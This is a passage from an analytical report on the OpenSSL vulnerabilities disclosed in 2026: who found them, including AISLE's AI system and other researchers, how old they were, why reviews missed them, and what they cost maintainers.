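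The developers could have relied less on a reviewer asking that question. For example, a rule that every function receives a buffer's size along with its address would have made the missing comparison in the PBMAC1 code easier to see. That rule would not have been enough for the IV flaw, because the helper did accept a limit and the caller passed the wrong one. A harness that decrypted messages would have covered that case. It could also have exercised the rest of the new AuthEnvelopedData code, although looking for crashes would not have revealed the forged-message flaw there (CVE-2026-34182), which OpenSSL fixed later.

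### Why the worst flaws were young

At least three people had worked on each change within the previous six years, so the explanation suggested by the PKCS#7 flaw from SSLeay, that bugs survive because nobody reads old code, cannot apply to these two flaws. CVE-2025-11187 was also not especially well hidden. AISLE reported it about a year after OpenSSL merged the code, and Hamza of Metadust found it independently a month later.

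Old flaws may even tend to be less serious than new ones. If serious errors in widely used code attract more attention than harmless ones, people will have found and fixed many of the serious ones over the decades. New code has not gone through this process. The January release fits that explanation, but twelve flaws are too few to establish it. The RFC 3211 error in password-encrypted CMS messages, one of AISLE's first finds, is a counterexample. It dated from 2009, caused an out-of-bounds write and received a Moderate rating.

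## Old flaws that remained after AISLE's search

In August 2025, AISLE found the RFC 3211 error in `kek_unwrap_key()`, a function that handles password-encrypted CMS messages. In May 2026, two other researchers reported another memory error in the same function. By 24 November 2026, OpenSSL had published at least 62 vulnerabilities in addition to January's twelve. Most of them were already in the library when AISLE began searching it.

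### Two errors in one function

When someone encrypts a CMS message with a password, OpenSSL derives a key from the password and uses it to wrap, or encrypt, a second key. The second key encrypts the text, and the message carries it in wrapped form. `kek_unwrap_key()` recovers it in five steps:

1. Check that the wrapped data is at least two cipher blocks long.
2. Decrypt the data into a buffer of the same length.
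3. Compare bytes 1–3, the check bytes, with bytes 4–6, the first three bytes of the key. Each check byte should be the exact inverse of its partner. If one isn't, the password was wrong.
4. Read the key's length from byte 0 and check that a key of that length fits.
5. Copy the key out, starting at byte 4.

CVE-2025-9230, the subtraction error from 2009, was in step 4. Because the function accepted keys that were too long, step 5 read up to eight bytes past the end of the buffer and wrote up to four bytes past the end of the destination. OpenSSL rated the flaw Moderate because an attack could have severe consequences but was unlikely to succeed. An attacker who doesn't know the password gets past step 3 only about once in 16.8 million (2²⁴) attempts.

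CVE-2026-9076 involves steps 1 and 3. Step 3 needs seven bytes of data, and two blocks of an ordinary block cipher always provide enough (32 bytes for AES). But the message specifies the cipher, and OpenSSL did not require a block cipher. An attacker could choose a stream mode, which encrypts any number of bytes and for which OpenSSL uses a block size of one. Two blocks are then only two bytes, so step 3 reads five bytes past the end of the buffer.

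An attacker can trigger this error without the password, because it happens while the function is still checking the password. However, the program does not reveal the extra bytes, and it crashes only if the buffer happens to end next to unmapped memory. OpenSSL therefore rated the flaw Low.

The second error was already present when Mráz announced the fix for the first on 30 September 2025, since it affects every supported branch back to 1.0.2. Anyone reviewing that fix could see the faulty guard and the seven-byte comparison a few lines above it. But the guard looks sufficient to someone who reads only this function and doesn't know that the sender chooses the cipher and that OpenSSL gives stream modes a block size of one. The first error was easier to see, because the subtraction was wrong for every cipher.

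AISLE's researchers had studied the function closely enough to propose a patch, but it is unclear whether their system missed the over-read or discarded it as harmless. A fuzzer with a harness that decrypted messages would have reached the second error much more easily than the first, because reaching the second did not require the right password. The fuzzer would still have had to change the cipher and shorten the wrapped key.

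Bhabani Sankar Das reported the over-read on 16 May 2026, and Haruki Oyama of Waseda University reported it on 20 May. Several people were examining this code at the time. Between 20 April and 18 May, OpenSSL received four separate reports of CVE-2026-42766, another flaw that goes back to 1.0.2. It causes a crash in password-based decryption when a message omits the field that specifies how to derive the first key.

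### The High-severity flaw in PKCS#7 verification

On 27 April 2026, Thai Duong of the security company Calif reported CVE-2026-45447, a *use-after-free* in the function `PKCS7_verify()`, meaning that the program keeps using memory after releasing it. By then the memory may contain something else, so the program can crash or, in bad cases, run an attacker's code. OpenSSL (2026) rated the flaw High in its 9 June advisory and credited Duong "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research".

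An application can pass the signed content to `PKCS7_verify()` as a BIO, OpenSSL's object for input and output. The message lists the hash algorithms that its signers used. According to the advisory, an empty list can make OpenSSL free the application's BIO by mistake. The way the library chains BIOs together explains how:

1. For each algorithm in the list, OpenSSL puts a hashing filter in front of the application's BIO.
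2. It reads the content through this chain, so that the filters compute the hashes.
3. At the end, it detaches the application's BIO and frees the rest of the chain, starting with the first object.

If the list is empty, there are no filters, so the first object is the application's own BIO. OpenSSL frees it, and the application, which still has its address, normally tries to free it again.

The new flaw occurs during the same operation as the type confusion CVE-2026-22796, which AISLE had reported 109 days earlier. Beck's scan for missing type checks could not have found it, because every value in the message has the right type. A reviewer had to check which part of the program was responsible for freeing the BIO and whether that still worked with no filters. OpenSSL's S/MIME harness stops before verification, so fuzzing with it could not have revealed the flaw either.

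The developers had rated the January flaw Low partly because PKCS#7 is outdated, but they still rated this one High because it might let an attacker run code. Applications that use the newer CMS functions to verify messages are not affected.

CVE-2026-45447 and CVE-2026-84782 both go back to OpenSSL 1.0.2, so they are at least eleven years old. Laurent Gaffie found the second, which was 2026's third High-severity flaw, in DTLS, the version of TLS for protocols that may lose packets. DTLS resends a handshake message if no reply arrives in time. If this happened while OpenSSL was partway through sending another message, OpenSSL could start reading from the wrong position and send leftover memory to the other side unencrypted. The consequence resembles Heartbleed's, but the error doesn't involve a length supplied by the attacker.

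Two of the year's three High-severity flaws dated from 2015 or earlier. The evidence therefore no longer supports the idea, suggested by the January release, that old flaws might be less serious than new ones because people find the worst errors first. The DTLS flaw was also in the TLS library, which auditors had examined more than any other part of OpenSSL, though it is unclear whether any of them read the retransmission code.

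### Errors next to the January repairs

Several flaws that OpenSSL fixed later in 2026 closely resembled ones it had fixed in January. The closest was CVE-2026-34181, which concerns the key length in PKCS#12 files that use PBMAC1. After the January fix, OpenSSL rejected keys that were too long but still accepted very short ones. An attacker could specify a one-byte key, which has 256 possible values, so a forged file had a 1 in 256 chance of passing the integrity check. Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat reported this on 2 March, five weeks after the January release.

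AuthEnvelopedData, the CMS format in which OpenSSL had failed to check the IV's length, also lets the sender specify the cipher and the length of the authentication tag. OpenSSL did not check those properly either. CVE-2026-34182 allows two attacks:

- An attacker intercepts a genuine message and leaves the wrapped key as it is, but replaces the cipher with AES-256-OFB, which has no authentication, and inserts different encrypted data. The recipient's program recovers the real key, ignores the tag and reports success. If the attacker can find out whether each decryption succeeds, they may be able to do what a holder of the message key could do.
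- An attacker shortens the tag to one byte and tries up to 256 values until a modified message passes.

Asim Viladi Oglu Manizada reported the flaw on 12 March, and OpenSSL received three more reports by the end of May. The error in `kek_unwrap_key()` has a similar cause, since in both cases the code relied on a message specifying the kind of cipher the format was designed for.

In August, OpenSSL disclosed a third flaw based on this assumption. Mráz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, described CVE-2026-63072, in which changing one byte of a valid CMS message makes OpenSSL unwrap a key by a different method. It reserves too little memory for that method and writes eight zero bytes past the end of the buffer.

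CVE-2026-45445 affects AES in OCB mode, as did CVE-2025-69418, the January flaw that could leave the end of a message unencrypted. If an application used the one-shot function `EVP_Cipher()`, OpenSSL ignored the application's IV. All messages encrypted with the same key used the same effective IV, which can reveal information about their contents. If the application also requested an authentication tag, the tag did not depend on the message, so an attacker who captured one message could attach its tag to any other data.

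Encrypting and decrypting a message with `EVP_Cipher()` would not have exposed this error, since both operations ignored the IV. A test could have caught it by encrypting the same text with two different IVs and checking that the results differed. OpenSSL's manual recommends other functions, which may be why nobody had written such a test. In July, after the June repair, Billy Brumley of the Rochester Institute of Technology reported that `EVP_Cipher()` could still accept an empty OCB message without checking its tag (CVE-2026-75803).

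Missing type checks also reappeared. CVE-2026-63076 is a crash in OpenSSL's code for requesting and managing certificates. The code got a value from a helper function that returned the type separately. It checked that the value was present but ignored its type. A search for code that reads the `value` member of an `ASN1_TYPE` directly would not find this flaw.

日本時事新聞's *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a flaw that OpenSSL disclosed in November because its September fix was incomplete. The original flaw let the other end of a QUIC connection make OpenSSL store about 400 MB of outgoing notices. The September fix did not make OpenSSL ignore repeated requests, so the notices could still pile up.

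### When several people found the same flaw

In January, OpenSSL credited only one person outside AISLE, Hamza, with any of the twelve flaws. Soon, separate finders were often reporting the same flaw. In its 7 April advisory, OpenSSL (2026) recorded independent reports for three of seven flaws, followed by six of 18 in June and four of nine on 25 August.

One of the April flaws, CVE-2026-28386, was an out-of-bounds read of up to 15 bytes in assembly code for AES-CFB, another mode of AES. It affected only version 3.6 on processors with certain recent instructions. Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout of AISLE reported it on 6 January, and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it independently on 10 March. The flaw was still unpublished then, so Gaynor could not have learned of it from an advisory.

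CVE-2026-28389 attracted the most reports. Some CMS messages use a method in which sender and recipient agree on a key. OpenSSL read an optional field in these messages without checking that it was there, and crashed if it was missing. The flaw goes back to 1.0.2, yet eight people in six separate groups reported it within 45 days:

| Date in 2026 | Reporter |
|---|---|
| 13 February | Nathan Sportsman, Praetorian |
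| 25 February | Daniel Rhea |
| 15 March | Jaeho Nam, Seoul National University |
| 26 March | Muhammad Daffa |
| 27 March | Zhanpeng Liu, Guannan Wang and Guancheng Li, Tencent |
| 30 March | Joshua Rogers, AISLE |

The last three groups also reported CVE-2026-28390, the same mistake in the code for another kind of recipient. OpenSSL does not credit the first three groups with reporting it. Those groups may have stopped at the first crash, while the others looked for similar code.

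AISLE's report came last, even though its system had found an overflow in the same CMS code the previous August. Praetorian's report arrived more than six weeks before AISLE's, but AISLE's account of the April release called the reports from Praetorian, Seoul and Tencent "simultaneous". AISLE also called Gaynor's report of the AES-CFB flaw simultaneous, although AISLE had reported that flaw first.

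No one reported the flaw for at least eleven years, and then OpenSSL received six reports of it in less than seven weeks. This suggests that many more people were searching OpenSSL in early 2026 than before. The January announcement probably drew some of them to the CMS code. Better AI tools may also have helped, but OpenSSL's advisory does not mention how any of those who reported the flaw found it.

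### The vulnerabilities published in 2026

The table is based on OpenSSL's vulnerability list for version 3.5 and its advisories. The list omits flaws that don't affect 3.5, such as the memory leak described in AhnLab's *OpenSSL Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-54876)*, which belongs to the September release. The figures for 24 November come from 日本時事新聞. The table mentions AI only where OpenSSL or the finder has said it was involved.

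| Date | CVEs | Severity | Main credited finders | Stated AI use | Oldest affected branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 12 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low | AISLE 12, Hamza 1 | AISLE's system, 12 | 1.1.1 or older: 7; 3.0: 1; newer: 4 |
| 13 March | 1 | Low | Viktor Dukhovni | None | Newer: 1 |
| 7 April | 7 | 1 Moderate, 6 Low | AISLE 5, Tencent 2, Daffa 2 | AISLE's system, 5 | 1.1.1 or older: 4; 3.0: 2; newer: 1 |
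| 9 June | 18 | 1 High, 5 Moderate, 12 Low | Gaynor 7, Das 3, AISLE 2 | Claude, 1 | 1.1.1 or older: 5; 3.0: 5; newer: 8 |
| 13 August | 1 | Low | Trail of Bits | None | Newer: 1 |
| 25 August | 9 | 3 Moderate, 6 Low | Trail of Bits 4, Das 2 | OpenAI, 2 | 1.1.1 or older: 2; 3.0: 3; newer: 4 |
| 29 September | At least 14 | 1 High, 12 Low, 1 not established | Das 4, Trail of Bits 2, AISLE 1 | None | 1.1.1 or older: 5; 3.0: 1; newer: 8 |
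| 10 November | 5 | Low | Five groups, 1 each | None | 1.1.1 or older: 1; newer: 4 |
| 17 November | 3 | Low | Trail of Bits, Das, Gaffie, 1 each | None | 1.1.1 or older: 1; newer: 2 |
| 24 November | 4 | Low | Gaynor 1, others not established | None | 1.1.1 or older: 1; newer: 3 |

The total is at least 74 vulnerabilities: three High, ten Moderate, 60 Low and one with no established rating. At least 26 go back to OpenSSL 1.1.1 or earlier, and 17 of those to 1.0.2. The table lists 49 flaws for the 3.6 branch from March to September, excluding one June flaw that affects only version 4.0. That count matches the branch's release notes.

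OpenSSL published the November flaws before releasing the corrected versions, which it planned for 1 December. Under its current policy, it fixes Low-severity flaws in the public source code, announces them in weekly batches and includes the fixes in the next scheduled release.

The finders marked "None" in the table may still have used AI. Gaynor works for an AI company, and AISLE described Tencent as one of several "AI champions", but OpenSSL's advisories give only names and employers in both cases. Two of the August flaws are credited to Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits "in collaboration with OpenAI", which leaves unclear what he did and what a model did.

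Earlier years had far fewer flaws. Cybersecurity Help's *Known vulnerabilities in OpenSSL Software Foundation OpenSSL* lists two from early 2025, and OpenSSL's own list adds four, for a total of six that year. AISLE had found three of the six. The June 2026 release alone contained three times as many flaws as all of 2025.

The number of advisories has changed much less, and counting only advisories would make 2026 look like an ordinary year. OpenSSL's *Security advisory list (txt)* has eight for 2022, eleven for 2023, nine for 2024, four for 2025 and ten for 2026 up to 24 November.

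### Why the numbers rose

The rise came mainly from a change in how many people searched and what tools they used, and they found so many flaws because so many had remained. A sudden increase in programming mistakes does not explain it. At least 65 of the 74 flaws were already in version 3.5.0, released in April 2025, so the developers had introduced them before most of the year in which they published only six.

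Changes in the library and in OpenSSL's decisions also contributed. Sixteen of the flaws concern QUIC, which was added fairly recently. The developers sometimes accepted a flaw they had first rejected, as with Agarwal's timing leak in SM2, so a few of the year's CVEs might have been ordinary bug fixes in an earlier year.

AISLE's share of the findings fell quickly, from all 12 in January to five of seven in April, two of 18 in June, none of the 10 in August and one of at least 14 in September. Its researchers may have turned to other software, since the company announced flaws in the video library FFmpeg and the network analyser Wireshark in August and September. Other people may also have reported some flaws before AISLE could. But AISLE's search was clearly far from exhaustive, because at least 48 of the flaws published after January were already in version 3.5.0 and OpenSSL credits none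 of them to anyone at the company.

One reason may be that different searches find different kinds of error. Nine of AISLE's twelve January flaws involved an out-of-bounds write or a bad pointer. Gaynor's seven in the June release, all reported on 16 and 17 April, included no memory errors. Apart from the two forgeries with short keys or tags and the OCB flaw, they were:

- a way to misuse a recipient's RSA key by observing how decryption fails;
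- a typing mistake that made OpenSSL check a new root certificate against itself instead of the old one;
- a key-exchange check that relied on a number supplied by the other side;
- two encryption modes that could accept forged empty messages.

Finding any of these flaws requires some understanding of what the cryptography should guarantee. AISLE's system had searched OpenSSL for months without reporting them.

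After the April release, for which its system had found five flaws and Anthropic one, AISLE argued that a system combining several models could find more than a single, very powerful one. Two months later the count was seven for Gaynor and two for AISLE, which also weakens that argument. Neither comparison is meaningful unless we know how much time and computing power each side used, and whether Gaynor used a model at all.

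The overlap between two searches can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. From January to March 2026, AISLE reported seven flaws that OpenSSL published in April and June. Gaynor reported eight in March and April, only one of which was among AISLE's seven. Gaynor therefore found one-seventh of AISLE's flaws. If Gaynor found about the same share of all the flaws, there were about 8 × 7 = 56 in total. This estimate is very uncertain, because a second match would have halved it.

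The estimate was also too low. OpenSSL published at least 61 flaws from April to 24 November, nearly all in code that existed when the two searches took place. The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but both searches are more likely to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate smaller. Discoveries had not stopped by then either. OpenSSL published twelve more flaws in November alone, although all were rated Low.

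## What the findings say about review by people alone

When AISLE announced the twelve January flaws, it said that finding so many in OpenSSL, including some that dated back to 1998, suggested that "manual review faces significant limits", even in mature and heavily audited code. The company attributed the limits to time, attention and the volume of code. It wrote that an AI system could run continuously and examine code paths that would take people months, but that this did not mean AI could replace human expertise.

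The claim as worded is modest, because nobody can read some 700,000 lines of code closely in the few weeks that an audit lasts. The more important question is which limit let these flaws survive, since better-directed human review could overcome only some limits. People may be unable to see such errors, or they may be able to but have had no pay or motive to read the code, or they may have thought the code too unimportant to read.

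These people's comments do not settle this. In statements published by AISLE, Mráz called independent research one of the most important sources of the library's security, and Matt Caswell, executive director of the OpenSSL Foundation, stressed "tight coordination between maintainers and researchers". Neither mentioned AI or said that human review had failed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier agreed with Fort that this AI security research works. He wrote in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, that AI was changing the field "faster than expected" and that both attackers and defenders would use it.

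Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, was "a little amazed" by the number of CVEs, according to Fort. In early 2026, Stenberg said at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, that AI analysers found things "in ways no other tools previously could find", a comparison with tools rather than human reviewers.

### Whether people could see the flaws

LibreSSL's history shows that people can spot errors of this kind. The developer miod corrected half of the timestamp flaw in 2014, according to OpenBSD's log, and added the missing PKCS#7 type check in July 2015. Two colleagues approved the 2015 change, according to the log of LibreSSL's copy. Both changes came years before language models could review code.

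A more recent example comes from July 2025, just before AISLE began its search, when a LibreSSL developer known as tb worked through the functions that add attributes to PKCS#7 messages. Tb found several memory leaks and a possible double-free, and called the work "spelunking in the gruesome gore" of the PKCS#7 and timestamp code. The commit messages in OpenBSD's log explain each error from the logic of the function, which suggests close reading, though a tool may have helped.

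Other discoveries by people are weaker evidence because the methods used are unknown. For example, Mráz's March 2026 advisory credits Viktor Dukhovni, an OpenSSL developer, with reporting and fixing a flaw internally, but does not describe how he found it. Hamza's method for finding CVE-2025-11187 is also unknown.

It seems more likely that people can see such flaws but usually don't. Two reviewers approved each change that introduced the High and Moderate severity flaws. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay on AI and security research, mentions experienced researchers who ran simple AI searches on software they had examined before and found handfuls of serious flaws they had missed. These researchers had the skill and the motive to find the flaws themselves. The essay gives no names or details, so this is only an anecdote, but it fits what happened in OpenSSL.

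A low chance of noticing a flaw matters less if many people read the code. If each reader independently has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw, three readers will all miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and ten will all miss it about 11% of the time. Few files get ten careful readings by people, but a machine can easily do that many.

The essay describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, uses this advantage. He runs a short script that prompts the model to look for a vulnerability, starting from a different source file each time, and then prompts the model again to check each report. The readings are not fully independent, since a model may repeat its own mistakes, so the benefit is smaller than calculated. Human reviewers also tend to share assumptions, such as that a sender will choose the kind of cipher a format was designed for.

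### Whether anyone had a reason to read the code

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that a shortage of expert attention has protected a lot of dull software. Researchers learned the obscure workings of font libraries because that knowledge helped them break into web browsers, which were valuable targets. They had no such reason to study equally important parts of less glamorous programs. The essay's author, who spent 15 years finding vulnerabilities for a living, recalls that the highest-impact findings tended to be boring.

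Reviewers had little incentive to look for the older OpenSSL flaws. Audit sponsors had mostly not asked anyone to read that code, and a researcher gains little reputation from a crash in an outdated format. The financial rewards can also be small. According to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, curl's reward programme paid just over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities from 2019 onwards, or about $1,100 each. A specialist who spent two full working weeks finding one would have earned about $14 an hour.

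Motive does not explain everything, however. LibreSSL's developers started their project to clean up OpenSSL's code and worked on it for more than eleven years, but LibreSSL still had the RFC 3211 length error when AISLE reported it to OpenSSL. busterb (2025) announced LibreSSL's fix in *LibreSSL 4.0.1, 4.1.1 released* on the same day as OpenSSL's.

The rush of reports in early 2026 also suggests that attention had been lacking, though better AI tools may explain part of it.

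### Whether the code seemed unimportant

OpenSSL's explanations of its severity ratings show how its developers regarded some of this code. They rated the timestamp flaw Low because the protocol "is not widely used" and the worst outcome is a crash, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-69420*. They gave similar reasons for their ratings of the flaws in PKCS#7 and PKCS#12.

LibreSSL's developers seem to have taken such flaws even less seriously. When tb fixed one of OpenSSL's April 2026 flaws, he called it a "minor issue" in the commit message in OpenBSD's log and put "security fixes" in quotation marks. That attitude may be one reason miod's 2015 fix did not reach OpenSSL.

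The developers were mostly right about the individual flaws, since ten of the twelve probably posed little danger to most users. But the code that handles an unimportant format can still contain a serious error. OpenSSL fixed a Low-severity crash in its PKCS#7 code in January and a High-severity flaw in the same code in June. Nobody could have known about the second flaw without reading or testing the code.

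Low importance also leaves reviewers with a lack of pay and motive, because sponsors do not buy reviews of code they consider unimportant. These two causes explain the missing checks in old formats better than any inability to see the errors. AISLE's argument is stronger for the High and Moderate flaws, because OpenSSL's developers had thought the affected features worth adding and several people had read the new code without noticing the errors.

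### Whether OpenSSL is a special case

A commenter on Fort's article suggested that OpenSSL was "a somewhat special case" because its code was in poor condition. The commenter cited a remark on the forum Hacker News that none of the twelve CVEs applied to BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL.

BoringSSL (2026), a table for users of Google's fork of OpenSSL, lists all twelve flaws as "Not affected". Google's developers had removed the relevant code for seven of them when they created the fork: those in CMS, PKCS#7, timestamps, OCB mode, the line-buffering filter, and PKCS#12 decryption and parsing. They attributed the other five to changes that OpenSSL made after the fork. For two of these five, they added that BoringSSL has its own code for the feature concerned.

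Some of the table's explanations are doubtful. It lists the PKCS#7 and timestamp flaws as introduced after the fork, although it also lists both modules as removed by Google. LibreSSL's developers found the first error and half of the second in code they had inherited from OpenSSL, so both flaws very probably existed when Google's developers started BoringSSL, and the removal is what protected its users.

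LibreSSL's developers kept most of this code and tried to improve it. Their copy contained at least five of the errors that AISLE reported in 2025 and January 2026. They had fully fixed one and half of another on their own. According to OpenBSD's log, both PKCS#12 errors remained until OpenSSL published its fixes. BoringSSL had none of the five because Google's developers had left the code out. In this small sample, removing code prevented more flaws than reviewing it did.

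Removing code also prevented later errors. The High-severity flaw entered OpenSSL in 2020 with a new feature in its CMS code. BoringSSL had already removed its CMS module, so nobody could extend it.

The same thing happened with a flaw published in April 2026, in which a malformed *delta CRL* could crash OpenSSL. A delta CRL contains only the changes to a certificate authority's list of revoked certificates since the last full list. BoringSSL (2026) lists the fork as unaffected because its developers had removed the code in November 2023. LibreSSL still had the code and needed a fix. tb wrote separately that the best solution was probably to remove support for delta CRLs.

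Besides removing code, Google's developers wrote some of their own and reviewed what they kept. BoringSSL supports compressed certificates, but its developers wrote that code themselves and correctly checked the uncompressed length. BoringSSL also still uses `ASN1_TYPE`, the structure behind the type confusions. After reading OpenSSL's January advisory, BoringSSL's developers checked every place in their library that accesses the structure and found no errors. Such a review is much easier in a smaller library. They had started adding checks for related types years earlier, though Stark (2022) noted in *Check some ASN1_STRING types in crypto/x509* that unit tests did not generally cover them.

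OpenSSL could not simply copy this approach, because many of its users need secure email, timestamps or old file formats. They would have to find another library, possibly one that receives less scrutiny.

The comparison also favours the forks because AISLE was searching OpenSSL, so its list could include flaws unique to OpenSSL but not flaws unique to BoringSSL. In March 2026, LibreSSL's developers fixed an error in a certificate verifier they had written. The verifier could write four bytes outside the reserved memory if a program set the maximum certificate chain length to the highest allowed value. The security company Calif had reported the error "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". A fair comparison would require searching each library with the same system and the same effort.

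Even if OpenSSL's code is unusually poor, that would not refute AISLE's claim. When another reader asked why bad code should give AI an advantage over people, one reply was that people get bored and frustrated, while a model can look for many kinds of error in many places at once. Another was that a bad codebase usually has more code and more common mistakes, which favours a reviewer who can read a lot without understanding it deeply. These are guesses, but they match the limits AISLE named. They also suggest that the results may apply less to small, well-kept libraries.

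The reader who raised the objection found AISLE's results in curl more impressive. AISLE's reports led to five curl CVEs in 2025, so its system also succeeded outside OpenSSL.

### Fixes that did not spread between the forks

In April 2026, tb wrote that LibreSSL's developers had fixed most of OpenSSL's latest flaws "a few years back" or had never had the affected code. One of those fixes was very probably for CVE-2026-28389, the crash that six groups reported to OpenSSL in early 2026. Tb mentioned a similar repair, made a couple of years before, in the elliptic-curve code that handles the kind of message involved in the crash. LibreSSL still had the same mistake in its RSA code, CVE-2026-28390, until April.

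LibreSSL therefore had complete fixes for one and very probably two of these OpenSSL flaws, and half of the fix for a third, years before OpenSSL did. Somebody had already found these errors, and OpenSSL's developers could have learned of them by regularly reading LibreSSL's list of changes. This would have taken some effort, because the two libraries have diverged and LibreSSL's commit messages rarely describe a fix as a security matter. But it would have required far less reading than a review of the whole library.

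### What the evidence leaves open

A list of CVEs is a poor record of what human review achieves. When a reviewer notices an error in a proposed change, the programmer corrects it and nobody issues a CVE, so the list includes the errors reviewers missed and hardly any of those they caught. The flaws AISLE's system caught before release received no CVEs either, but the company has an interest in publicising them.

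The list also leaves out the flaws that nobody has found. A commenter on Schneier's blog argued that "what matters is the vulnerabilities left behind, not the ones found". Other people found dozens of flaws that AISLE's search had missed, so if surviving flaws show the limits of human review, they also show the limits of the AI system.

Fort's figure of 13 out of 14 is AISLE's share of the OpenSSL vulnerabilities with a 2025 CVE number. A team's share depends on how hard it searches and how many others are searching. The figure shows that AISLE found far more than anyone else reported in that period, but not what other people would have found with the same effort.

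AISLE also wrote that some of the flaws had escaped "thousands of security researchers". Many people have studied OpenSSL, but there is no record of how many opened the timestamp code or the line-buffering filter. Far fewer people appear in the histories of these files, and most of them were working on something else.

None of the OpenSSL audits was a controlled comparison with an AI system. The auditors examined different versions and different parts of the code, and AISLE has not disclosed what its search cost. Two other comparisons come closer but are also uncontrolled. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes two searches of the same software, first by hand and later with AI, but does not mention how long either took. In September 2026, AISLE advertised six new CVEs in curl, where it said systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. That comparison included only AI systems, and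 it was made by the company whose system came out ahead.

Researchers could now use OpenSSL's 2026 record to run a fairer test. They could give version 3.5.0, which contained at least 65 of the flaws published that year, to a team of auditors, a team with fuzzers and an AI system, each with the same budget. They could then count how many of the known flaws each found and how many false reports each made. The main difficulty is that newer models may have been trained on the advisories, and auditors may remember them. To avoid this, the researchers would need to use flaws that OpenSSL had confirmed but not yet published, or a less widely discussed library.

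### The work that people still do

OpenSSL's developers had to decide whether each of AISLE's reports was correct, how serious it was and how to fix it. The day after the January release, Demi Marie Obenour questioned several of the severity ratings on the oss-sec mailing list. The flaw in reading key names allowed only one byte to be written outside a buffer, but Obenour pointed out that attackers had exploited one-byte errors before, and linked to an account of such an attack on ChromeOS. Mráz (2026), in *Re: OpenSSL Security Advisory*, replied that this flaw was much more constrained. He also agreed that some applications might accept PKCS#12 files from strangers, but thought this was uncommon enough to keep the rating at Moderate.

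Neither of them could settle such questions from the source code alone, because the answers depend partly on how other people's programs use the library.

The fixes also took more work than their length suggests. Beck's patch for the PKCS#7 and PKCS#12 type confusions added 12 lines and removed three, but three other developers reviewed it. For the timestamp flaw, Beck found the reported error in a second function.

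A correct report can still lead to a faulty repair. When LibreSSL's developers fixed the error in their certificate verifier, they also changed how the library counted certificates in a chain. A test with a package for the Rust programming language failed, and they had to restore the old behaviour the next day.

### The load on maintainers

Only some of the reports that waste maintainers' time are worthless AI-generated text. About three-quarters of the reports that curl received in 2025 were neither worthless AI text nor descriptions of real vulnerabilities. Some of those reporters may have used AI, but many were probably people who had misunderstood the code or found a harmless bug.

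Stenberg wrote in October 2025 that curl usually received two or three security reports a week. At that rate, with one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, his team had to work through seven to ten weeks of reports to find one. He ended the reward programme in January 2026, mainly because of the poor AI-generated reports. But he also credited AI tools, chiefly those of AISLE and the company ZeroPath, with reports that had led to several hundred bug fixes.

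Good reports also create work. Someone has to confirm the flaw, write or check the patch, prepare it for every supported version and agree a publication date with other projects. Fort warned that maintainers could burn out if reports increased but the number of people handling them did not. He also expected the usual 90-day limit for fixing a flaw before publication to come under pressure. OpenSSL has already come close to that limit. According to tb, who accused OpenSSL of having "sat on" the report, the project learned of the delta CRL flaw on 8 January 2026. It published the fix on 7 April, 89 days later.

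Several people may also report the same flaw, and the developers have to read each report to know whether it is a duplicate. Tb wrote that CVE-2026-28390 "was reported by too many to list".

The work continues after OpenSSL publishes a fix. After OpenSSL announced a Low-severity flaw without a new release, one respondent complained on the mailing list where Mráz posts advisories. The respondent predicted that security scanners at companies that distribute the library would flag the flaw, and that engineers would spend thousands of hours finding out why there was no fixed version and silencing the warning. This is a guess by someone who wanted a new release, but even a much smaller figure could exceed the time OpenSSL saved by not releasing a new version.

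### Checking new changes with AI

AISLE's system also checks proposed changes to OpenSSL and curl. Catching a flaw at this stage saves most of the later work, because nobody has to write an advisory or repair a released version.

Fort has published some developers' reactions to the system's reviews but few figures. The system reviewed a proposed cipher for OpenSSL and raised six possible problems. One team member wrote, "I'm impressed by this catch!" Another thought that one of the problems revealed a pattern worth checking in all ciphers of the same type. Stenberg now routinely asks the system to comment on his changes to curl. Fort did not report how many of the six problems were real, or how often the developers reject the system's comments.

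OpenSSL lists AISLE as an in-kind supporter, meaning the company contributes services instead of money. This suggests that the developers find the system useful. It also means that the developers who praise the service receive it as a donation.

The number of CVEs in 2026 is a poor measure of whether these checks work, because most of the flaws were in the library before AISLE began searching it. A better measure would be the number of flaws people later find in code the system has checked. That will take time to measure, since the High-severity CMS flaw went unreported for more than five years after two reviewers approved the change.
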